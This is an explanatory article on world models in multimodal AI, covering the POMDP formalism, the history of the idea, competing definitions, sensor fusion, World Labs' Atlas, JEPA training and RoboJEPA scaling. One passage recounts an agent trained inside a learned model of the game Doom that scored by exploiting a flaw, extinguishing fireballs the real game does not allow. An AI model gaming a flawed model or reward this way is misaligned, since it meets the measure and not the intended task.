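# World models in multi-modal AI systems: how they are built, how they support agency, and whether they amount to understanding

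## What a world model is and what it has to do with agency

A world model is a learned model of an environment's state and of how that state changes, especially when an agent acts. The idea developed in psychology and control engineering long before large neural networks. It matters to artificial intelligence because a machine that can predict the effects of its actions can compare possible actions before choosing one. Current systems learn world models from images, video, language, sound, 3D data and signals from a robot's joints. "Multi-modal" refers to this mixture of inputs.

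### A drawer, a cup and a decision process

Suppose a robot arm has to fetch a spoon from the bottom drawer of a small chest on a table, and a cup is blocking the drawer. If the arm pulls the drawer open, the drawer will push the cup, which may slide or tip over and spill. The arm can also move the cup first.

The *state* is the actual condition of the world, including where the cup stands, whether it is full, and how stiffly the drawer runs. The *observation* is what the arm senses of that state, such as a camera image and its own joint angles. The observation is incomplete because the camera cannot see into the cup. Pulling the handle is an *action*. The *transition function*, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. If the arm pulls the handle while a full cup is in the way, the function gives a substantial probability that the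 table ends up wet. A *policy* is a rule that maps the agent's observations and goal to an action.

These pieces fit together in a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the formalism that most of this literature shares. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the rest of the past.) Slightly simplified from Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, it runs:

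- sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)
- oₜ ~ O(oₜ | sₜ)
- hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)
- aₜ ~ π(aₜ | hₜ, g)

The world moves from one state to the next with a probability that depends on the agent's action. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state but may not fully reveal it. It keeps a history h of its observations and actions, and its policy π picks the next action from that history and the goal g. The best policy has the largest expected sum of rewards, where each reward r(sₜ, aₜ) measures progress toward the goal.

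Since the arm never sees the state itself, the ideal agent would hold a *belief* b, a probability for each possible state, and revise it after every action a and observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts the state after the action, and the factor in front corrects that prediction using the new evidence. In a hypothetical example, the arm starts with a probability of 0.5 that the cup is full. It nudges the cup, and a force sensor registers a resistance that full cups produce nine times in ten and empty ones once in ten. The probability that the cup is full rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, which makes the case for moving the cup first considerably stronger.

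Trained networks rarely compute such beliefs exactly. They compress the history into a *latent state* z, a list of numbers that represents the state, and predict the next z from the current z and the action. Zhu cautions against confusing z with s, the state of the kitchen itself. The network's z is not guaranteed to correspond one-to-one with s.

The world model is the learned approximation of P and O, and is separate from the policy. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, calls the world model descriptive because it approximates what will happen, and the planner normative because it chooses what to do about it. If the arm floods the table, the repair depends on whether the world model wrongly predicted that the cup would slide, or the model predicted the spill but the planner's objective did not count spills as bad.

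### From tide predictors to Doom

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) set out the essentials of the idea. He broke reasoning into three steps: a thinker translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into an expectation or an action. Craik thought machines could do this too. Kelvin's tide predictor, built from pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds up oscillations much as the tide does, and Craik counted any physical system with such a shared "relation-structure" as a model. An organism that carries a small-scale model of the world and "of its own possible actions" can try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arise. Including these actions makes it a model for an agent. Craik also recognized that every working model is limited because it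 is an analogy, and will somewhere show properties that the original lacks.

Philip Johnson-Laird developed a related theory by studying language, and published it in his 1983 book *Mental Models*. In this theory, people understand a description by building a model whose structure matches the situation's as far as possible. If the cup and the lamp are both left of the drawer, two models fit, so nothing follows about where the cup is relative to the lamp. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, report that people reason faster and more accurately when the premises allow only one model. They also point out that Craik, unlike Johnson-Laird, did not require a model to match the situation's structure and thought that reasoning itself relied on verbal rules.

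Engineers, meanwhile, were building models to control systems. When they knew a system's equations and could measure its state, they computed the best action directly. When the state was hidden, they estimated it with the kind of filters just described. When they did not know the equations, they fitted them to recorded behaviour, which is called system identification. For example, given enough trajectories of a system sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Baₜ + noise, least-squares regression recovers the matrices A and B. Much of what is now called world modelling is system identification using neural networks and camera images. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) traces the term "world model" to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a module of that name learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

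World models owe their popularity mostly to Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models*, which they presented as a distillation of papers from 1990 to 2015. Their agent for a car-racing game had three parts. A vision network of about 4.3 million parameters (adjustable numbers) compressed each frame into 32 numbers. A memory network of about 420,000 parameters predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and a running summary of the past. A controller with 867 parameters turned the current 32 numbers and that summary into steering, acceleration and braking. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the vision and memory networks on 10,000 rounds of random driving, without using the score.

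With the vision network alone, the controller averaged 632 points over 100 random tracks, and a larger controller averaged 788. The small controller averaged 906 when given the memory network's summary, passing the 900 that counts as solving the game, so the gain did not come from a bigger controller. The summary's numbers carried information about what was coming, and the agent used them without doing any planning.

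For the shooting game Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber went further and trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions. The agent scored well there, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that it did so by learning to extinguish incoming fireballs, which the real game does not allow. Craik had foreseen this kind of breakdown, in which a model has a property that the original lacks, and here the agent learned through training to exploit that property.

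### One name, several things

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, the term has stayed close to these origins. A world model is a transition function plus a predictor of reward, and an agent uses it to plan or to practise. Some of these models predict images, while others predict only the next latent state, the best known being the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Computer vision researchers more often mean a generator of video or 3D scenes, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, which produces a navigable world frame by frame. People who build agents out of language models may use the term for a second language model that predicts, in text, what a web page will show after a click. Researchers who study the insides of networks use it for a representation that a network develops without anyone designing it. For example, a network trained only on the moves of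 the board game Othello was found to contain a representation of the board.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs generates 3D scenes, complained of this muddle in an essay quoted by Fortune (2026). She noted that video models with beautiful but impossible flames and physics engines that get combustion right are both called world models. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) instead sorts the field by output: renderers produce images, simulators predict how states change, and planners propose actions. This helps, but the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory objects in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that one internal model could serve all three purposes. The taxonomy also leaves open what that internal model is.

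*OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the usual mathematical definition of a world model as three probability distributions, for transitions, observations and rewards, but warns that many tasks fit the formulas without doing what a world model is supposed to do. Definitions in words are therefore needed to exclude those tasks, and they differ a good deal in how much they exclude.

Zhu defines a world model most broadly, as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. This definition includes a learned floor plan of a kitchen, even though the plan predicts nothing, but excludes a hand-written physics engine because it isn't learned.

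The Shanghai team defines a world model as a compression of the state transitions of the *physical* world under finite computing resources, and requires it to handle all the senses, cope with data that arrive at different rates, and work from a local, partial view. Neither the floor plan nor the text simulator of web pages meets this definition. Read strictly, it would also exclude Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, which had one sense and operated in a game. But the team applies it more loosely, and includes the video generator Sora in its own chart of representative world models. Elsewhere it reserves the label for systems that maintain an internal state, model how that state changes over time (and under intervention, where relevant), and make testable predictions. These conditions are more useful than the formal definition, whose demand for every sense is better read as an ambition.

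Chu and colleagues require a world model to support "intervention-aware transition queries", meaning that it must be able to predict what would happen if someone took one action rather than another. The model can be of a web page or a social situation as well as a physical space such as a kitchen. A floor plan does not meet this requirement. Neither does a policy alone, which selects actions without predicting their effects, or a video generator that continues a scene the same way whatever anyone does. However, their lowest level of world model is less strict and includes predictors that take no action as input. The stricter requirement is more useful for questions about agency because an agent needs to know what its own choice would change.

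### Four tests and three levels

Chu and colleagues turn their definition into four tests. The first concerns *rollouts*, chains of predictions in which each predicted state feeds the next. To fetch the spoon, the arm must predict the reach, the grip, the moved cup, and the open drawer. Small errors compound, so if a handle's predicted position drifts by two millimetres per step, the gripper will soon miss it. The natural way to measure this is to plot success against the length of the chain, but most benchmarks test only one length and so don't show the length at which a model starts to fail.

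*Sensitivity to intervention* is the degree to which the predicted future changes when the action does. To test it, an evaluator can run the model twice from the same scene, once with a plan in which the arm moves the cup before pulling the drawer and once with a plan in which it just pulls. The predictions should differ in whether the cup stays upright. A model that shows the same smoothly opening drawer both times is useless for planning, however realistic its images. Evaluators can measure sensitivity as the share of altered actions that detectably change the prediction, or as the size of that change relative to the change in the action. According to the survey, evaluators neglect this test more than the tests of rollouts and constraints, which is unfortunate because it bears most directly on agency.

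*Consistency with constraints* means that predictions obey the laws of their domain. The drawer must not pass through the cup, and the cup must not stay in the air after the arm lets go. A model may respond to every change of plan and still break such rules. For physical scenes, evaluators can measure how deeply objects overlap or whether energy increases without a source. For software, they can run the program and compare the result with the prediction.

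The last test is *closed-loop use*, in which the arm predicts, acts, looks at what happened and predicts again. Chu and colleagues separate this from the other tests because a weather model can pass those without choosing anything. Being a world model is therefore different from being an agent, at least by definition.

The survey's three levels describe what a system can do at a given moment, not separate kinds of system. A *predictor* gets single steps right, such as predicting that the drawer will touch the cup if pulled one centimetre. A *simulator* chains these steps into rollouts that are coherent, respond to changes of plan and obey the constraints. An *evolver* revises its model when the evidence contradicts it. Suppose the drawer keeps sticking although the model predicts that it will slide freely. An arm that only pulls harder has changed its plan but not its model. To count as an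 evolver, it would have to use its records to trace the failure to a cause, such as friction in the runners, store a lasting correction, and check that the correction does not worsen its predictions for other drawers before relying on it. Like the drawer example, the survey's own example of an object that keeps slipping from a robot's gripper is an invented illustration, not a report of a working system.

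### Two senses of grounding agency

Agency, in the minimal sense of selecting actions toward goals, does not obviously require a world model, since even a thermostat selects actions. The claim that world models *ground* agency therefore needs clarifying, and it can mean two things.

It can mean that an agent chooses its actions because of their predicted effects. The arm moves the cup because its model predicts a spill otherwise, and if the prediction changed, the choice should change too. Or it can mean that the agent's representations are about real things, so some pattern in the network stands for this cup and can misrepresent it.

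Either of these senses can apply without the other. Training inside the model selected the Doom agent's moves for their predicted effects, but the fireballs that went out in the model corresponded to nothing in the game. A network might also track the cup so well that a probe, a small classifier trained to read facts from a network's internal activity, can recover its position, while the policy doesn't use that information and pulls anyway. Evidence for one sense is therefore not by itself evidence for the other, though arguments about artificial agents often switch between the two.

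Three questions follow. The first is whether a learned model can predict far enough ahead, and with enough sensitivity to the agent's choices, to be useful for planning. According to one theorem, sufficiently general agents must contain a world model, even if nobody built one in. The second is whether the model represents the agent as well as its surroundings. Craik included the organism's own possible actions in the model, but the formalism has only a symbol for the action, and it leaves out the arm's reach, strength and blind spots unless the state includes them. The third is whether having such a model amounts to understanding. The Shanghai team treats understanding as primary and prediction as serving it, but by "understanding" it means compressing sensory data into stable representations of entities, relations and mechanisms. Philosophers disagree about whether a system that does this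 thereby understands drawers and cups.

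## How images, language, sound, 3D and body signals become one state

Before a model can predict what a pull on the drawer will do, it needs an estimate of the current state. The robot arm's cameras, microphone, force sensor and joint sensors each contribute part of that estimate, and so does a sentence such as "the cup is full". In *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write every observation as o = e_φ(s), where s is the hidden state that all views share and φ specifies the view, such as a camera's position or what a verbal description emphasizes.

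Suppose the cup is in one of nine squares, arranged three by three in front of the chest, and is either full or empty, which makes 18 possible states. A camera facing the chest shows that the cup is in the middle column but not how far it is from the drawer, which leaves six. A camera at the side shows that the cup is in the nearest row, which leaves two, because the cup is in the drawer's way but could be full or empty. Another camera at table height can't show which, because the cup is opaque, but tapping the cup with the gripper might, since full and empty cups sound different. A new sensor is useful to the extent that it detects what the existing sensors miss.

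Real sensors are noisy, so they shift probabilities instead of striking out states. If two sensors err independently once the state is fixed, their evidence multiplies:

p(s | o₁, o₂) ∝ p(s) p(o₁ | s) p(o₂ | s)

The nudge in the earlier example raised the probability of a full cup to 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If full cups give a dull sound 80% of the time and empty ones 30%, a dull sound raises the odds to 9 × 0.8/0.3 = 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96. This calculation assumes that the nudge and the sound are independent evidence. An arm that received the same force reading through two channels and counted it twice would reach 81 to 1 without any new evidence. Neural networks usually don't have this formula built in and have to learn from examples which of their inputs repeat each other.

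### From sensor readings to tokens

Most large multi-modal models are transformers, networks that operate on a sequence of *tokens*. A token is a list of numbers, and all the tokens in a sequence have the same length. Each modality therefore has an *encoder* that first turns its input into tokens.

The encoder cuts an image into square patches. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 16 × 16 gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens, and each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. Each text token is a word or piece of a word, with its own learned list of numbers. For sound, the encoder typically measures the energy at each frequency in short overlapping windows. With a new window every 10 milliseconds, one second of tapping yields 100 measurements, which the encoder can merge into fewer tokens. The encoder can cut a depth map, which records the distance at each pixel, into patches like an image,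 and it can group neighbouring points in a 3D scan. The seven joint angles of an arm fit into a single token.

These lists have different lengths, so the network multiplies each by a learned matrix that converts it to a common length. If that length is 1,024, the matrix for the image patches has 1,024 rows and 768 columns.

The network also needs information about where and when each token belongs. Without it, a basic transformer treats the patches as an unordered set and can't distinguish a cup on the left of the drawer from one on the right. Designers therefore add codes for each patch's row and column and for the time of the reading. With several cameras, row and column are not enough, because the same pixel position corresponds to a different line of sight in each camera. One remedy is to describe each patch by the ray that runs from the camera's centre c through the patch in direction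 d. The ray's *Plücker coordinates* are the six numbers (d, c × d). Because (c + td) × d = c × d for any t, these numbers are the same for every starting point on the ray, so they describe the line itself. *RAYNOVA* (2026), a model that generates driving scenes, encodes the relations between such rays across cameras and moments so that it can handle different camera arrangements and the car's own motion. Other networks estimate the camera parameters from the images. *VGGT* (2025) uses a fairly standard transformer to produce these parameters, along with depth maps and 3D points, from a set of images in a single pass.

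The tokens then exchange information through *attention*. Each token i computes a query qᵢ, and each token j computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. Token i's update is a weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, with weights αᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where d is the number of entries in each key and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Training can adjust these computations so that the cup's patch in the front image draws heavily on the cup's patch in the side image and on the word "full". After many such layers, each token carries information from the others. The whole set of tokens, or a smaller set compressed from it, serves as the latent state. "One state" is a loose term for this, since it is often thousands of lists of numbers, with none labelled "cup".

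The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of tokens. One image of 196 tokens gives 38,416 pairs, and four such images together give 614,656. This is the main reason designers compress images before combining them, which means choosing what to discard.

### One network or several

In *early fusion*, one network trains on tokens from all the modalities from the start. The alternative, *late fusion*, takes encoders that were each trained separately and joins them afterwards through a small connecting network. Many vision-language models use the second method, attaching an image encoder to a finished language model. (Older papers also use "late fusion" for systems that merge only the final decisions.)

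Late fusion takes less compute, and its builders can replace a camera encoder without retraining everything else. But each encoder discards information before it has access to the other inputs. With two cameras 10 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cup one metre away appears 100 pixels further to one side in one image than in the other. A shift of 99 pixels would put the cup about a centimetre further away. If each encoder retains only which 16-pixel patch contains the cup, the error in its distance can approach 20 centimetres. Each encoder has described its own image adequately, but depth depends on the exact difference between the images, which no later network can recover. Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of vision-language models, arguing that their reasoning stays mostly linguistic because they align images with a language model's internal space.

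Early fusion avoids this premature summary, but builders lose the benefit of specialist encoders trained on far larger datasets of a single modality. They also need data in which the modalities occur together, which is scarce for everything except images, text and sound. Adding a sensor later may mean retraining the whole network.

### Atlas

Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, announced a large recent test of the single-network approach in *Atlas* (1 September 2026). The company pretrained the model, also called Atlas, from scratch on text, images, video and 3D. Atlas takes images and the exact positions and angles of the cameras, and generates what another camera would show, including up to a minute of 1440p video. It can also produce explicit 3D, as clouds of points or as "Gaussian splats", small translucent blobs that together look like a solid scene.

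In one of the company's demonstrations, views constrain a state much as the two cameras constrain the position of the cup. From a single photo of a garden, Atlas generated an aerial view that showed the garden accurately but invented everything around it. Adding a photo of the cottage next door made the cottage accurate too, and a third photo, of the main house, replaced the last large invention. An agent would need to know which parts of the aerial view were invented, but a finished picture doesn't mark them. In a forum thread that johnsutor (2026) opened, a user who identified as a World Labs cofounder described a more cautious mode, in which Atlas estimates depth only for the pixels in the input photos and adds nothing hidden from them. The same user said that photos of a real place must overlap, or the cameras' positions cannot be worked out.

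World Labs' technical summary *Atlas: Autoregressive View Synthesis from Reconstruction to Generation* (December 2026) explains the mechanism. Atlas has 14 billion parameters and trains on sequences of up to 128 views of 1280 × 720 pixels. It generates one frame at a time by diffusion, starting from noise and removing it in steps. Each frame's tokens attend to one another and to all earlier frames, whether those came from a camera or from Atlas itself. During training, a noisy copy of each frame attends to clean copies of the earlier ones, as it will during generation. Since a photo of a doll's house can look just like one of a full-sized house, the designers also add "scale anchors" to settle the size of a scene that has only one view.

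Atlas represents a world as a collection of images, each tagged with a camera position, a time or both. A 3D map is an optional output. This approach lets the company train on ordinary pictures and video, which are far more plentiful than 3D data.

Rubloff, in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*, reports that outside raters judging camera-controlled video preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 75% of the time and to Seedance 2.5 94% of the time. SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs debuts Atlas, a world model showcase* (2026) describes the test as a blind comparison of how well each video followed the intended camera path. Part of Atlas's lead may therefore come from the input format, since it receives the path as exact geometry while many video generators work from a verbal description.

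World Labs also reports that Atlas, after further training on depth data, outperforms specialist 3D reconstruction models. But a large general model might do better simply because of its size. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) found that the error of one such specialist kept falling as the network grew from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters and the data from 2,000 to 2 million sequences. World Labs also found that pretraining on images and pretraining on video each improved the 3D predictions, which is better evidence that one kind of data helps with another.

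As Rubloff points out, all the September figures come from World Labs, which also reproduced the rival systems' scores itself. The company published no paper, model card or code at the time. The December report gave the model's size and design, but the code and weights are not due until early 2027. Outsiders have been able to try the model since 12 November, when the company released it with an interface for developers, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights*. They cannot yet test directly what each data type contributes, because that would require retraining the model with that type left out.

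By the stricter definition of a world model, Atlas handles one kind of action well, which is moving the camera. The cofounder in the forum thread placed it between a renderer and a simulator, said motion within scenes still needed work, and confirmed that it does not predict actions for a robot.

### Pictures as steps in reasoning

Wu and colleagues distinguish two capabilities of world models. *World reconstruction* estimates the state from several views and uses that estimate to derive an unseen view, as Atlas does with the garden. *World simulation* predicts what follows an action. The researchers then ask whether a model that can both write and draw reasons better when it draws the intermediate states.

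The researchers fine-tuned BAGEL, an open model that generates text and images, on worked solutions to seven kinds of puzzle. The solutions came in up to three formats. The first gave the reasoning in text without stating the current state. The second wrote out the state in symbols, such as coordinates or a grid of characters. The third inserted a generated image after a reasoning step, for example the sheet of paper after one unfolding. The table shows the results, along with the best score of any general model the researchers tried without fine-tuning in January 2026.

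| Task | Capability | Best general model | Did images help BAGEL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the holes in folded, punched paper | Simulation | 27.0% | Yes |
| Track objects through a series of changes | Simulation | 75.4% | Yes |
| Follow a bouncing ball to a numbered hole | Simulation | 55.3% | Yes |
| Solve a maze | Simulation | 83.9% | No |
| Solve the box-pushing game Sokoban | Simulation | 99.3% | No |
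| Infer an unseen side of a stack of cubes | Reconstruction | 53.3% | Yes |
| Locate things from several photos of a real scene | Reconstruction | 49.6% | On some questions |

On paper folding, solutions with images needed less than a quarter as many training examples to match the accuracy of solutions with written states. On the cube stacks, the researchers also checked whether the intermediate views were correct apart from colour. The written views scored close to zero, although about half the cases required only mirroring a view already given. The drawn views stayed above 50%. On stacks larger than any in training, images still gave an advantage of roughly 10%.

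Two controls make it less likely that BAGEL was just bad with words. A vision-language model that was built on the same language model but cannot draw did about as well as BAGEL on the written formats, and worse than BAGEL did with images. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved results in every format it was tried on but did not close the gap.

Writing or drawing the state does not always help. Wu and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that doing so cannot reduce uncertainty by more than the information the observations carry about the state, or by more than the information the next reasoning step requires about it. Solving a maze requires only a pair of coordinates, so a picture adds a lot of detail that no step will use and creates new opportunities for error. BAGEL did slightly better on mazes when it didn't write the coordinates. After fine-tuning, probes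 could read them from its internal activity almost perfectly, so writing them down was apparently unnecessary.

The experiments support the claim that a model should represent a state in a format that preserves what the task requires, which was an image for folded paper and stacked cubes. They do not show that images are better than words in general. For the ball and the changing objects, the researchers left out the format with written states because the model could not measure coordinates reliably, so images beat only text that did not track the state explicitly. A model with a measuring tool might do better. In the real scenes, images helped consistently only with questions about where an object or a region lay relative to the camera.

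### Clocks, touch and shortcuts

Combining modalities also creates problems that neither Atlas nor the puzzles test much. The first is timing. A camera might deliver 30 frames a second, a force sensor 1,000 readings a second, and a person one instruction a minute. If the gripper strikes the cup with a force of 10 newtons for 5 milliseconds, averaging the readings over one camera frame gives 1.5 newtons, which could be mistaken for a light touch. Keeping every reading preserves the peak but adds 33 tokens per frame. Delays also cause errors. If images arrive 50 milliseconds late while the arm moves at half a metre per second, they show the arm 2.5 centimetres from where the joint angles place it. Timestamps such as those in Atlas let a network learn to correct for this if the clocks agree.

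For touch and force, the problem is a lack of data. The internet is full of pictures of cups, but a record of how hard a cup resists a push exists only if a machine with a suitable sensor has pushed one. Sensors also vary. A soft fingertip that photographs its own deformation produces a quite different signal from a gauge in the wrist, so laboratories cannot easily pool their recordings. Video is a partial substitute, since it shows that the cup slid but not how much force that took. Even Atlas, which World Labs calls an "omni" model, works on text, images, depth maps and timestamps, so it has no direct information about weight or friction.

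Finally, a network may receive a modality but not use it. Suppose nine out of ten cups in the training data are full. A model can be right 90% of the time by always giving "full" a probability of 0.9, whatever the force sensor registers. With the usual loss function, the average size of the error signal is then 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a model that guesses evenly, so the part of the network that handles force receives a much weaker training signal. Language often causes the same problem, because the wording of a question can reveal the likely answer without the image.

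Overall accuracy can hide this. A better check is to swap in the force readings from a different trial and see whether the prediction changes when it should. Developers can also blank out one modality at random during training, or balance the data so that no single modality is enough. A reasoning trace is not a reliable check, since models can reach the right answer through wrong intermediate steps, as Wu and colleagues note.

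## Predicting the next state in an abstract representation

Once the arm has a latent state for the kitchen, it must predict how that state will change if it pulls the handle. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) predicts that change without predicting the next camera image. Yann LeCun proposed it in 2022, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta.

### The case against predicting pixels

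LeCun's argument starts from the fact that a camera records many details that are hard to predict and irrelevant to the outcome. When the drawer opens, the handle's path is fairly predictable, but the glint on the cup and the steam above it are not, and they don't affect whether the cup falls over. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of every blade of grass in a field, and *OmniRAS* (2026) gives smoke and glare in surgical video.

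Suppose a shift of the cup changes 500 of an image's 50,000 pixels by 20 brightness levels each, while noise changes every pixel by about 3. Missing the shift adds 500 × 20² = 200,000 to a network's squared error, while the noise adds about 50,000 × 3² = 450,000 to every network's error. The network with the lowest error still tracks the cup, so prediction is still possible. But the noise obscures part of the training signal, and a model that has to reproduce images also uses capacity on texture and lighting.

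In the notation of *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a JEPA computes

- z_x = f(x) and z_y = f(y)
- ẑ_y = g(z_x, c)
- loss = d(ẑ_y, z_y)

Here x is what the network receives, y is what it has to predict, c is extra information such as the action, and d measures distance. The encoder f also produces the target z_y, so training can remove details from z_y that x does not help to predict, such as the steam.

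Small controlled experiments support the argument. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) tested models on steering a point across a plane to a goal. Latent prediction held up better than reconstruction of the input as the unpredictable noise and the number of planning steps grew, with the largest gap at 25 steps. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) used synthetic systems whose true state is known. JEPA training recovered that state well across a range of noise levels, while several networks trained to reconstruct their input quickly got worse as noise increased. The paper does not, however, reject reconstruction in general.

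The argument conflates unpredictability with irrelevance. Steam is both unpredictable and irrelevant, but the pattern on the kitchen tiles is irrelevant and perfectly predictable, so training does not push a JEPA to discard it. Which way a cup tips may be hard to predict and still matter a great deal.

### Collapse and its remedies

When the encoder produces its own targets, training can end in *collapse*, where f maps every image to the same list of numbers. Then g can predict that list perfectly and the loss is zero, although the latent state contains no information. This cannot happen in the same way when the model predicts pixels, because the target image is fixed.

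One group of remedies changes how the targets arise. Assran and colleagues hide patches of a video and minimize

‖P(Δ, E_θ(x)) − sg(E_θ̄(y))‖₁

where x is the video without the hidden patches, y is the full video, Δ marks the missing positions, E is the encoder and P the predictor. The double bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute differences. The *stop-gradient* sg makes training treat the target as a constant, so the prediction moves toward the target but the target does not move toward the prediction. The target encoder's weights θ̄ are a slow running average of the trained encoder's weights θ. A constant encoder would still score perfectly, but in practice these two devices keep training away from it. They also make the loss hard to interpret, since the targets drift. *OmniRAS* therefore warns that a falling loss need not mean better features, and recommends checking with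 probes.

Assran and colleagues used this method to train V-JEPA 2, an encoder with up to a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of video. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) extended the loss to the visible patches and to intermediate layers of the encoder. According to TechTalks' *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026), this ties each token more precisely to its place in the scene.

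A simpler remedy is to freeze a pretrained encoder and train only the predictor. This keeps the prediction targets fixed, but the predictor cannot recover any information the encoder discarded.

*LeWorldModel* (2026) instead trains the encoder and predictor together and pushes the distribution of latent states toward a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. This rules out an encoder that gives every input the same latent state, because those states would have no spread. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) recounts that a JEPA can recover the world's true variables, up to a rotation or reflection, if they fit a particular Gaussian model. It also stresses that accurate prediction does not in general guarantee this recovery, because a network can exploit correlations without capturing causes.

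*Inverse dynamics* adds a small network H that has to work out the action from two consecutive latent states, with the loss ‖H(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖². Suppose the arm moves one centimetre left or right equally often. If the latent state is constant, H can do no better than to output zero, and its squared error is always 1. To get below that, the encoder must register the arm's movement. But the arm's movement alone reveals the action, so nothing in this loss requires the encoder to keep the cup. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, therefore also train a network to recover measured positions and velocities from the latent states. They compared success rates on four simulated tasks:

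| Protection against collapse | Crossing two rooms | Reaching | Pushing a T-shaped block | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| Gaussian constraint | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |
| Inverse dynamics | 94% | 63% | 83% | 85% |
| Inverse dynamics and measured state | 100% | 85% | 98% | 87% |

The first two rows come from the LeWorldModel paper, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. Still, no remedy that works without measured states is best across the whole comparison. A simulator supplies those measurements automatically, but in a real kitchen someone would have to track the cup during training.

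### RoboJEPA

Assran and colleagues turned V-JEPA 2 into a world model for a robot by freezing the encoder and training a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. Using this model, a robot could pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 8 October 2026) describes Meta's successor, which pairs the frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder with predictors of up to 8 billion parameters.

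The training data combine 23 public datasets from 12 robot platforms, including single arms, two-armed machines and humanoids. They contain 15,022 hours of video, counting each camera's recording separately, and 6,692 hours of demonstrations with synchronized actions, counting each demonstration once. Because of this difference in counting, the gap between the two totals doesn't show how much of the robots' activity lacks action records.

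At each time step, the encoder turns a 240 × 320 image into 15 × 20 = 300 tokens of 1,664 numbers each. With two cameras, a step has 600 visual tokens, followed by one token for the action and one for proprioception, the body's own position. The sequence runs

(z₁, a₁, s₁), (z₂, a₂, s₂), …, (z_T, a_T, s_T)

where z stands for the visual tokens and s, in this paper, for the body state, not the state of the whole world. Each token can draw on its own step and the previous seven, but never on later ones. From each visual token, the predictor outputs the token for the same patch one step later. It does not learn to predict the body state, which the system usually gets by adding the action to the current one.

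Action formats vary between robots. A single arm may need seven numbers, for movement, rotation and grip, while a two-armed robot may need fourteen. RoboJEPA has a separate linear encoder for each of 26 combinations of robot and action format. Zholus and colleagues found that training the model on the same demonstration with the actions written in several formats, such as gripper displacements and joint velocities, improved it without extra compute.

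Training minimizes the average of two losses:

- L_TF = Σ ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖₁
- L_AR = Σ ‖z̃_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖₁

Both sums run over time steps and cameras. In the *teacher-forcing* loss, L_TF, the predictor receives the encoded real images up to step t and predicts step t+1. In the *rollout* loss, L_AR, it receives only the first few real images and all the actions, and predicts later steps from its own earlier predictions, written z̃. Teacher forcing alone never exposes the predictor to its own errors, which compound when the robot plans several steps ahead.

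Given a picture of the desired result, the robot searches for actions whose predicted outcome is close to that picture in latent space.

### What more compute buys

Zholus and colleagues trained eight sizes of predictor, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured the average error over nine-step rollouts in scenes absent from training, both for a real Franka arm and in simulated kitchens. At each training budget C, counted in arithmetic operations, they took the lowest error of any size and fitted

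L(C) = A C^(α − γ ln C) + E

E is the error that remains no matter how much compute is used. Because γ is positive, each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger proportion of the error above E than the one before, whereas the proportion would stay constant if γ were zero. The fitted values for the real arm (α = 1.91, γ = 0.023) imply that a tenfold increase removes about 46% of that error starting from 10²⁰ operations and about 67% starting from 10²². But E is 0.218, so the total error in the second case falls only from about 0.23 to 0.22. The researchers conclude that the models are close to saturation and that further progress probably needs more varied robot data.

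They fitted the formula to models of up to 2 billion parameters and then compared its predictions with the results of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. For the real arm, the predictions were off by 0.0006 on average, against 0.0020 for an ordinary power law. That is impressive, but the researchers chose this formula out of four because it did best on the large models, so the test was not fully blind. The fitted floor, E, dropped when they lengthened the training rollouts from two steps to ten near the end of training and added sharper images, which shows that E is not a limit set by the world.

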